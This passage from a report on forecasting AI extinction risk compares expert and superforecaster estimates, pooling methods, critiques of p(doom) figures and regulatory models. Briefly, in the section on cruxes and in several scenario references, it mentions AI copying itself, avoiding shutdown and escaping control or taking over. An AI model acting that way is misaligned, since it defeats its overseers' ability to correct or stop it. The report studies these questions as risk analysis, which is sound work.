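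But the median chance of a scenario and the median risk within it may come from different forecasters, and combining them doesn't always give the median total risk. Suppose three forecasters see no extinction risk from slow progress. The first gives rapid progress a 10% chance and a 10% risk of extinction if it happens, the second a 50% chance and a 2% risk, and the third a 90% chance and a 50% risk. Their total risks are 1%, 1% and 45%, so the median total is 1%. Multiplying the median chance (50%) by the median risk (10%) gives 5%, five times the median total.

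The "rapid" scenario is also open-ended, so the 10% could be an average of very different futures. For example, the expert might think that a quarter of rapid futures bring superintelligence by 2030 and carry a 25% risk, while the rest carry a 5% risk. If she then became certain of superintelligence by 2030, her total would rise to 25%, even though her view of how dangerous each future is hadn't changed. The 10% limit therefore applies to rapid progress as the panel imagined it, and Hubinger may be imagining something faster.

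### When both sides assume that AI arrives

If speed explained most of the disagreement, estimates should converge once everyone assumes advanced AI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute collected some evidence on this after its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and experts worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. According to a summary by Hadshar and the Institute, the median superforecaster ended with a 0.38% chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert ended with 3%. The tournament counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction.

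In a follow-up survey, some of the participants estimated the risk by 2100, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The table compares their answers with their tournament forecasts.

| Median forecast by 2100 | No assumption | AGI by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% |
| AI experts | 2% | 6% |

Both groups raised their estimates, but they didn't converge much. The ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' fell from nine to six, but the gap grew from 1.8 to 5 percentage points. The follow-up may also exaggerate the effect of AGI, because its question about human extinction didn't name AI as the cause, and superforecasters in the main tournament had already put the chance of extinction from all causes at 1%.

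The participants' reasons help explain why the gap remained, because they disagreed about a question that an earlier date for AGI doesn't resolve. Some argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would gain little from killing them, which would take a lot of resources. Others replied that an AI has many possible ways to kill everyone and might need to succeed only once.

The tournament also gives a rough way to turn LEAP's catastrophe forecasts into extinction forecasts. Superforecasters thought extinction from AI by 2100 was about 18% as likely as a global catastrophe from AI (0.38% against 2.13%), and AI experts thought it was 25% as likely (3% against 12%). If the same proportions held for LEAP's median expert and she were certain of rapid progress, she would put the risk of extinction by the end of the century at 1.8% to 2.5%.

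*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a smaller study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, examined the disagreement in more depth. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023, the study brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

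The two groups' estimates hardly changed. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the project's arguments were not what had changed their estimates. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

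The two groups also agreed that powerful AI, defined as AI that surpasses human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, would probably arrive by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median worried participant 88%. If neither group sees any risk without such AI, the implied risk once it arrives is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group, so their views on whether it will arrive explain almost none of the gap.

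### Disagreement about what follows powerful AI

The worried group and the sceptics disagree about the speed of change after powerful AI exists. Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. METR's time horizons and the ECI cover an earlier stage of AI development, and this disagreement is closer to one about takeoff.

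The groups' estimates are much closer over a thousand years. The median worried participant gave a 40% chance that AI does severe harm to humanity, and the median sceptic gave 30%. These figures don't show that the groups agree on the danger and disagree only about its timing, because the thousand-year question also covered outcomes other than extinction, such as large falls in population and very low well-being. If the sceptics' 30% came from a risk that was the same every year, the chance of severe harm by 2100 would be about 2.7%, more than twenty times their 0.12% for existential catastrophe. The sceptics must expect the danger to come mostly after 2100, or expect most of the harm to stop short of existential catastrophe, or both.

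The study lists four long-term drivers of the disagreement:

- how long AI will take to go far beyond human ability in all relevant domains
- how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to extinction
- whether killing every human will stay difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

Only the first is plainly about speed, although faster progress could also make the fourth harder.

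Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates of the long-run risk. Progress on many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects turned out to be poor cruxes. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even the answer to a top question like this would, on average, close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

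It is hard to find a single question whose answer would probably bring two distant groups' estimates together, and part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction at 0.12% but would raise that to 10% on learning that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. She can give that discovery at most a 1.2% chance (0.12 ÷ 10), because otherwise her estimate would already be higher.

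The two groups were also waiting for different evidence. The worried participants' best cruxes mostly concerned alignment research, while the sceptics' concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. These differences reflected different starting assumptions. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Worried participants reasoned from the many large animals that died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived.

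These 22 people can't represent everyone who thinks about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues chose them because they disagreed strongly, and found the worried group through the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Their answers also date from early 2023. The Hugging Face break-in is close to the kind of real-world demonstration the sceptics said would matter to them, so asking the same people again would be useful.

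### Dates and risks in surveys of researchers

Larger surveys of AI researchers show shorter timelines alongside higher risk estimates. AI Impacts, a research group that has run such surveys since 2016, carried out its fourth in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the main results. The researchers' median estimate of when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power rose from 5% to 10%.

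Moving the expected arrival of AI from 2047 to 2042 doesn't by itself explain the higher risk estimate. The risk question has no deadline, so an earlier arrival doesn't bring any extra danger into the period it covers. The earlier date should raise the estimate only for people who think there is now less time to prepare, or who had doubted that such AI would ever arrive.

The doubling may also exaggerate the change in opinion. In the 2024 survey, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%. If two in every hundred researchers had answered 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%. To show a link between timelines and risk, AI Impacts would need to check whether individual researchers who expect AI sooner also expect it to be more dangerous.

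The sample also has problems. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading venues in 2023, and about one in ten replied. Portfolio adds that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the frontier companies, which now publish less at those venues.

The technology publication Cybernews ran a smaller and more recent survey of 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% said AGI already exists and another 24% expected it within two years. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or higher. The two groups are similar in size, but they needn't be the same people. Asked about the main danger of the next ten years, 38% chose malicious use by humans,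 the most common answer, and almost half expected AI's effect on humanity to be good overall. Many researchers evidently think AGI is here or close without expecting it to end in disaster.

About 56% of those surveyed wanted to slow or pause the most powerful models. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development, probably based on the same survey.

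A survey's results can depend more on how its organisers find experts than on several years of news about AI. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of a global catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 12%. LEAP's median expert gave 5% in 2026, after four years of rapid progress. The panels contain different people, so the lower figure doesn't show that anyone became less worried.

### Measuring the two kinds of disagreement

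*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* is the best attempt to measure how much disagreement comes from the speed of AI progress, though it concerns the economy. Economists gave the probability of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. They also gave low, middle and high forecasts of outcomes such as GDP growth, once without assuming any speed of progress and once assuming rapid progress. The researchers fitted a distribution to each person's answers and used it to infer a forecast for slow and moderate progress combined. They then pooled the distributions and split the total variance, a measure of spread, into four parts. The table shows the result for GDP growth in 2030.

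| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

The disagreement is in the second and fourth rows, with about 98% of it in the second, so the economists disagreed mainly about how a given level of AI would affect growth. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, the corresponding figures are 39.7% and 0.2%.

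The economists did disagree about speed. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But the median economist expected GDP to grow by 3.3% a year if progress is rapid and 2.5% with no assumption about the speed of progress, so the forecast depended little on which scenario someone thought likelier. With two scenarios, the last row of the table is the variance in people's probabilities of rapid progress, multiplied by the square of the difference between the average outcomes, so even a big disagreement about speed adds very little when that difference is small.

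The result contradicts Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. The study may understate how much disagreement about capabilities matters, because two economists could both assume "rapid" progress while imagining AI with different capabilities, and the method would count the resulting difference as a disagreement about economics. The researchers think this effect is small, because respondents' written reasons showed that they understood the scenarios similarly. They acknowledge that the survey may have missed the people with the most extreme views on AI progress, who often dominate arguments about extinction.

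The same method would need some changes to work for extinction. GDP growth can take many values, but extinction either happens or doesn't, so a person's own uncertainty about the outcome would far outweigh everything else. Comparing people's probabilities directly would work better. In this invented example, Clara is worried and David is sceptical.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if rapid | Risk if slow | Total risk |
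|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 80% | 30% | 10% | 26% |
| David | 20% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.36% |
| Clara with David's view of speed | 20% | 30% | 10% | 14% |
| David with Clara's view of speed | 80% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.84% |

Clara's and David's estimates start 25.6 percentage points apart. This gap shrinks by only 2% if David adopts Clara's view of speed, but by 47% if she adopts his, so how much of the disagreement speed explains depends on who changes their mind. It depends less on this when the estimates are compared as ratios. Clara's estimate starts at 72 times David's, and the ratio falls to 31 if he adopts her view of speed and to 39 if she adopts his. On a logarithmic scale, speed then accounts for about 20% or 14% of the gap, respectively.

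LEAP's rule that speed alone can't raise the median expert's estimate above 10% therefore applies to people like David, who start with low conditional risks. Someone like Clara could cut her estimate almost in half by changing only her view about speed.

To test why estimates disagree, researchers would need to ask each respondent for the probability of every scenario and the risk of extinction within it, using the same definition and deadline for everyone. The scenarios would have to distinguish AI that matches the best humans from superintelligence and specify how long takeoff lasts, because the adversarial collaboration found a large disagreement about the speed of that transition. The researchers would also need many respondents at both extremes, and should decide in advance whether to measure the gap in percentage points or as a ratio.

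### Whether errors about speed should reduce trust

Most groups have recently underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened in the 18 months after he made his own in March 2025. He found that superforecasters and the public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

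| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks that people do with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | OpenAI claimed a solution in September 2026 |

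The last row is the most striking because its forecast comes from the same AI Impacts survey as the 10% median for extinction or disempowerment. Todd cautions that formally validating the proof could take several years, though he says AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

Todd chose the measures and scored his own predictions. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, he had expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He may have overestimated the companies' revenue. The measures also favour fields such as mathematics and coding, where AI has advanced fastest. He notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

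A forecaster who underestimated the speed of AI progress should at least give fast progress more weight. The LEAP exercise shows that this raises the total risk estimate only modestly for someone who puts the risk under rapid progress at 10%. An outsider deciding whom to trust could change their estimate much more.

Suppose the outsider thinks there is an 80% chance that the sceptics understand AI better than the worried group does. Weighting the sceptics' risk estimate of 0.2% and the worried group's 20% accordingly, she gets 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 20%, or about 4.2%. AI then progresses at a pace that the sceptics had given a 10% chance and the worried group 50%. By Bayes' rule, her trust in the sceptics falls from 80% to (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 44%. Her estimate of the risk rises to about 11%, although she has learned nothing new about how dangerous AI is.

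This update makes sense only if a group's forecasts of speed and danger are based on the same understanding. They partly are for people who rely on a general rule that the world changes slowly. But that rule also gave good forecasts for GDP and employment, so its record is mixed. We should lose the most trust in low estimates that depend on AI arriving late, and much less in those that depend on how hard it would be to kill everyone. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much to trust the better forecasters of AI in 2030 on the risk by 2100.

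Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the organisers of the 2022 tournament instead rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure gave a median extinction risk of 0.24% by 2100, compared with 3% among all the AI experts. This is weak evidence for the lower figure, because the top fifth was only five people. The method also measures how well people know one another's opinions, and Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters.

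### Pooling estimates that are far apart

Someone who can't decide which group to trust may want to combine their estimates, but the result depends heavily on the method. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.2% is 10.1%. The other common method takes the geometric mean of the *odds*, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 for the first estimate and 0.002 ÷ 0.998, or about 0.002, for the second. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 0.022, which is a probability of about 2.2%.

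The geometric mean of the odds depends on people's ability to tell one tiny probability from another, which they do badly. If the sceptic lowers her estimate from 0.2% to 0.0002%, the geometric mean falls from 2.2% to 0.07%, while the ordinary average falls only from 10.1% to 10.0%. The ordinary average depends mostly on the highest estimates. With nine forecasters at 0.2% and one at 20%, the average is 2.2%, compared with 0.3% for the geometric mean and 0.2% for the median.

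The ordinary average is the right choice for someone who thinks that exactly one of the two groups has the correct model and that each is equally likely to have it. The calculation is then the same as adding up scenarios by their weights. The geometric mean makes more sense if both groups have the same evidence and err by multiplying the odds by too much or too little. In the dispute over AI risk, the groups start from different assumptions about the world, which favours the ordinary average, though not necessarily with equal weights.

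Neither method combines the separate information that different people have. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* points out that even an average of well-calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and two people each learn a separate, independent fact that raises their estimate to 80%. Both methods give 80%, but someone who knew both facts should say 94%, because each fact multiplies the odds by four.

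Reporting a published survey involves the same choice between the mean and the median. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the mean answer was 18.3%, nearly twice the median of 10%, because about a quarter of the researchers gave 25% or more.

The combined estimate also depends on whether one pools the totals or the beliefs behind them. The ordinary average of Clara's and David's totals is 13.2%. Averaging their chances of rapid progress and their risks first, and then combining the scenarios, gives only 10.3%. The second method gives a lower figure because it leaves out the link between Clara's beliefs: she thinks rapid progress is both more likely and more dangerous than David does.

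## Judging and using estimates under deep uncertainty

Combining estimates only helps if at least some of them contain information about the real risk. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology, doubt that any contain enough to guide policy. They made this case in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and republished it in October 2026 because p(doom) figures were again shaping public debate. They don't mind academics making such estimates, but they object to governments restricting people's freedom because of them, since a government owes the public an explanation and a forecaster's hunch doesn't provide one.

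### Why the numbers may mean little

A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a trusted model or a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for extinction caused by AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, which statisticians call a *reference class*. Choosing a different group might change the estimate by 20%, which is a small enough difference for selling insurance. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for AI, but we can't use any of them to estimate how likely people are to build superintelligence or to lose control of it.

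A good model can make up for a lack of observed cases, as it does with asteroids. Thousands of small impacts let researchers extrapolate to large ones that nobody has observed, and physics and data from nuclear tests show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and end agriculture. AI risk depends on future inventions and on how governments behave, and no comparable theory covers those. The formulas of Growiec and Prettner and of Gan don't solve this problem, because they derive their results from inputs that are guesses.

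That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the organisers' graph. The participants had spent months on the subject, but their written reasons were mostly speculation about what a powerful AI might do, according to Narayanan and Kapoor.

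### Testing forecasters on rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor think a track record can't show whose judgment to trust about very unlikely events. They imagine two forecasters answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, except that she says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the perfect forecaster gets the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

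Those numbers are so large because the comparison averages over all the questions, and the two forecasters agree on 99% of them. Checking only the questions where the cautious forecaster said 1% is much easier. Those events happen about half as often as she predicts, and roughly 3,000 such questions would usually be enough to show this. Larger errors are even easier to detect. If she says 1% when the truth is one in a million, 300 independent questions will probably produce no events. If her 1% were right, the chance of that would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

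Forecasters can be tested on rare events, but not on events much like extinction caused by AI. A forecaster who is reliable about rare storms or coups may still be wrong about superintelligence, so the missing reference class is the more serious problem. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, suggests testing AI forecasters on related events that happen more often, such as model releases and security incidents that stop short of disaster. Success would show that a forecaster understands AI development, but it would be much weaker evidence that the forecaster can predict whether a dangerous system would go on to kill everyone.

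As a substitute test, the tournament scored experts on how well they predicted one another's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the best-scoring fifth of experts put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1.1%, while the worst-scoring fifth put it at 32%. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that this kind of scoring doesn't solve the problem of the missing reference class.

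They also list reasons why estimates may be too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They deliberately leave out reasons why estimates may be too low, because they think those who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. That rule is reasonable for a political argument, but anyone trying to estimate the risk needs both sets of reasons, especially since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated the speed of AI progress.

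### Deciding not to act

A government that ignores all the estimates still has to decide what to do, and its decision implies something about the risk. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 trillion and cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and the government normally spends up to $5 million to save a life. Eight billion lives are then worth $40,000 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the risk is above

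1 ÷ (0.1 × 40,000) = 0.025%

A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor ask why it should matter whether policymakers put the risk at 1% or 0.01%, but it matters here because the two figures lie on opposite sides of that threshold.

But the low threshold also illustrates their worry. Almost nobody can rule out a 0.025% risk of something unprecedented, so the same arithmetic could justify spending trillions on one speculative danger after another. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. They want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development because they think such restrictions would probably increase the risk.

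A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can know that restrictions would raise it. The reader added that a good policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high. The comment is a sound objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence about restrictions, but it doesn't make anybody's 10% estimate of the risk more reliable.

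Another commenter pointed out that p(doom) leaves unclear what people are assumed to do about the danger. If everyone is sure that engineers will deflect an approaching asteroid, the chance of an impact is close to zero, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection. Likewise, when someone cites a low estimate of AI risk to argue against safeguards, the estimate may depend on those same safeguards.

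Other replies defend numbers as a way to communicate. Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting platform Metaculus and so has an interest in the matter, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for such events can be useful for policy. An attached summary adds that numbers let others track who has been right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor don't ask forecasters to stop publishing numbers, but they doubt that numbers help when experts only want to signal worry, and prefer a blunt statement in words. But the psychologist Barbara Mellers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that replacing numbers with phrases makes geopolitical forecasts less accurate, and her co-author Jeffrey Friedman said that precise numbers helped especially with very rare events such as mass atrocities. Those forecasts could be scored against outcomes, so the result applies only loosely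 to AI extinction.

Stating a risk as a number doesn't always make its meaning clear either. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone with a figure about a thousand times lower.

### How the answer format changed the estimate

The 2022 tournament also produced a survey experiment on the public's estimates of extinction risk. The organisers first asked 912 college graduates for a percentage, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, they showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. The respondents then filled in X in "a 1-in-X chance". Their median answer was 1 in 15 million,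 which is 750,000 times lower than the first. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which mattered more. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that a risk generally seems smaller to people as a percentage than as a frequency such as 1 in 20. Someone with a fixed amount of worry might therefore choose a higher number when answering in percentages. But the format alone probably doesn't explain a 750,000-fold difference, and the examples probably contributed too. The median was close to the chance of a newborn becoming president, and people who had no idea of the answer may have placed extinction next to the rarest thing they had just read about. Another experiment could test the two explanations separately by giving some people the examples in percentages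 and others the 1-in-X format without any examples.

The result shows that most of the public had no stable estimate, so neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million deserves much weight. Its implications for experts are less clear. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the Institute, speaking personally, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected it to be weaker in the tournament itself, because most experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader answered that a much weaker effect could still be huge. If the format changed the AI experts' answers by a factor of only a thousand, their median of 3% would become about 1 in 33,000. The Institute, which calls the tournament the XPT, listed better ways to ask about low probabilities among its research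 priorities in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*.

Until someone runs that test on experts, the difference between 0.1% and 0.01% in a survey may reflect experts' habits with numbers as much as their beliefs about AI. Surveys could easily guard against this by asking each expert in both formats and showing them any contradiction.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

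A forecaster who is unsure of her inputs can give each of them a range and calculate the risk across the whole range. This often produces a different answer from a single calculation with average inputs. Suppose she thinks these three growth rates are equally likely:

| Doublings of AI capability per year | Doubling time | Risk of extinction within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 1% |
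| 3 | 4 months | 4% |
| 5 | 2.4 months | 25% |

The average growth rate is three doublings a year, which carries a risk of 4%. But the average of the three risks is (1% + 4% + 25%) ÷ 3 = 10%. In this example, fast growth raises the risk much more than slow growth lowers it, so a calculation that uses only the average growth rate misses most of the risk.

The risk at the average rate can also overstate the average risk. If the three risks were 2%, 40% and 50%, the risk at the average rate would be 40% and the average risk only 31%. The "average rate" also depends on what is averaged. Averaging the doubling times instead of the growth rates gives 6.1 months, or about two doublings a year, which would put the risk somewhere between 1% and 4%.

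In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay posted under the name Froolow, Bates applied ranges to a chain of conditional probabilities. Bates estimated the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, and argued that the risk was more likely than not below 3%. Bates reasoned that when the uncertainty about each step is very wide, most combinations contain at least one very unlikely step, which makes the overall risk low.

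For example, suppose a chain has three independent steps, and we think each step's probability is equally likely to be 95% or 5%.

| Steps at 95% | Chance of this combination | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 in 8 | 86% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 4.5% |
| One | 3 in 8 | 0.24% |
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.01% |

In seven of the eight equally likely combinations the risk is below 5%, and in half of them it is below 0.3%. But the average over all eight is 12.5%, the same as we would get by entering 50% for each step. Using ranges doesn't lower the average risk, but it does show that nearly all of it comes from one combination.

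The main objection to Bates's headline figure concerns the choice of average. The geometric mean of the risks in the table is 1.0%, and the geometric mean of the odds is equivalent to a risk of 1.3%, both about a tenth of the ordinary average. In the discussion under *Dissolving AI Risk*, a reader thought the essay had greatly exaggerated how confident we should be that the geometric mean is the right choice. Bates accepted much of this criticism and said there was also a reasonable argument for the ordinary mean.

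The ordinary mean is the right average for a person deciding what to do now if the range describes her own uncertainty about which world she lives in. Someone who boards one of eight planes at random, when one of them will probably crash, is in danger even though the typical plane is fine. A geometric mean is easier to defend for pooling the opinions of people who share the same evidence, as the previous section explained.

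Whether the steps are independent matters even more than the average. If the three steps are either all 95% or all 5%, the mean risk rises from 12.5% to 43%. The steps in AI risk are probably correlated to some degree, because rapid growth could make several of them more likely at once. A simulation that draws each input separately would leave out this correlation.

Bates's way of presenting the results is still useful. If most of the risk lies in a minority of possible worlds, research that shows which world we are in could be very valuable, and so could policies that leave time for it.

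### Planning without agreed probabilities

Planners speak of *deep uncertainty* when people can't agree on the right model or on the probabilities of its inputs. In their review of AGI forecasting for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts as a source of scenarios to prepare for. Military planners don't wait until they agree on the probability of a war over Taiwan before working out how to respond to one. They choose scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and demand preparation. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of the RAND review, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

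One standard way to compare policies without probabilities is to look for the policy with the smallest *regret*, which is how much worse a policy does in a scenario than the best policy for that scenario. The losses in this table are invented.

| Policy | Loss if progress is slow | Loss if it is fast but manageable | Loss if it is fast and dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 10 | 100 | 80 |
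| Build the ability to stop quickly | 3 | 5 | 40 | 20 |
| Stop now | 30 | 30 | 20 | 30 |

Carrying on is best if progress is slow, and stopping now is best if it is fast and dangerous. Building the ability to stop is never far worse than the best option, so it has the smallest maximum regret. But if the preparations worked less well and the loss in the dangerous case were 60 instead of 40, the maximum regret of building the ability to stop would be 40, and stopping now would have the smallest maximum regret.

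This method relies on an implicit judgment of probability, because planners must decide which scenarios are likely enough to include. They leave out an alien invasion, which would also have serious consequences and demand preparation, because they consider it too unlikely. Someone who thinks the same about AI takeover would delete the dangerous column. The largest regret from carrying on would then drop from 80 to 5, barely more than the 3 for building the ability to stop. Scenario analysis therefore works best when people disagree about whether a risk is 1% or 20%, but it does little to settle whether the risk is worth considering at all.

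Sarma and colleagues want plans to include triggers, meaning observations that make everyone reconsider. Their examples include AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own and AI that automates more than half of AI research. The first trigger could be met within months or remain years away, depending on which tasks count and how often the AI has to succeed. Todd estimates that the best models have a time horizon of 30 to 40 hours, which is only one or two doublings short of a two-week project, but on real research tasks at OpenAI, agents succeeded only half the time on tasks lasting two or three hours.

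Sarma and colleagues also think different policies should depend on different evidence. Safety measures should respond to new AI capabilities, while help for workers can respond to actual job losses. They want forecasters to ask how a risk would change under particular policies, because a government can't tell from a 20% estimate alone whether anything it does would help.

### A speed limit on a new technology

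In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) work out what a regulator should do when it doesn't know how much a company knows or how selfish the company is. The technology in their model is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody is sure which. The company can scale it up but never back down. Both sides learn by waiting, because some side effects take time to appear, and by scaling up, because larger systems reveal more. The company always knows at least as much as the regulator. It is more willing to take risks than society is, either because it doesn't bear all the harm or because it gets an especially large share of the gains.

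Suppose full use of a technology would bring society 10 units of benefit a year if it is safe and 60 units of harm a year if it isn't, and the chance that it is harmful is 10%. Starting at once brings an expected 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 units a year, or 30 over ten years. If three years of study would show whether the technology is safe, waiting brings an expected 0.9 × 10 × 7 = 63 units over the same period, because society gets seven years of benefit if it is safe and avoids all the harm if it isn't. A company that receives all the benefit but bears only a third of the harm expects 70 units from starting at once and 63 from waiting, so it won't wait unless someone forces it to.

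If studying the technology is uninformative and people can learn only by using it at a tenth of full scale for three years, society should accept a small risk. The expected value is then about 60 units, even though society would have to keep the small system if the technology proved harmful.

The regulator's best policy is a cap on the technology's scale that rises or stays the same as the regulator learns more. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself. The company may expand more slowly, and it pays no tax below the cap.

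Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other system of taxes and limits has a better worst case than the cap, whatever the company knows and however much it likes to gamble. If the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't do better than steering the technology itself, so no policy can guarantee more than that. The cap never does worse, because a company that stays below it must have learned something that makes waiting attractive. Since the company is more willing to gamble than society is, society also gains when the company chooses to wait.

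They also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only policy that both offers the same guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it. That matters for AI because a company might ignore a threatened limit if it expects the government to give in.

The guarantee covers uncertainty about the company, but not uncertainty about the danger. The regulator still needs a starting probability that the technology is harmful. In the example above, waiting three years is better only if that probability is above about 4.8%. At 1%, starting at once brings 93 units and waiting brings 69. Forecasters' estimates of extinction risk from AI fall on both sides of 4.8%, so they could all accept the theorem and still disagree about the speed limit. They would at least have a simpler question to settle, since the policy depends only on which side of the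 threshold the risk lies. (Gan's guarantee in the earlier section on calculating risk covers a different unknown, how productive safety research is.)

The model also assumes one company, no foreign rival, and a regulator that can measure the technology's scale and enforce any limit. Learning by doing assumes that people will notice a system is harmful while they can still stop scaling it up. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the first clear failure would be fatal, people could learn about the danger only by waiting and studying. Koh and Sanguanmoo do extend their result to cases where waiting also gives researchers time to make the technology safe, provided that making it safe is no easier at larger scales.

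Abaluck would use forecasts to set such limits. AI models with access to a company's code would estimate the chance of specific disasters if its current plans went ahead. If an estimate was high, work would pause until it fell. He thinks a 10% risk of extinction within a year would clearly call for immediate action, but leaves the right threshold to further study. His proposal relies on the kind of forecast that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust, so it depends heavily on whether accuracy in forecasting frequent events carries over to disasters.

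### A checklist for published estimates

1. *Outcome.* Find out whether the figure is for the death of everyone, a permanent loss of human control or a disaster that most people would survive.
2. *Date.* An estimate without a deadline can't be compared with one for 2036. Even critics slip here: Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and then gives his deadline as 2030.
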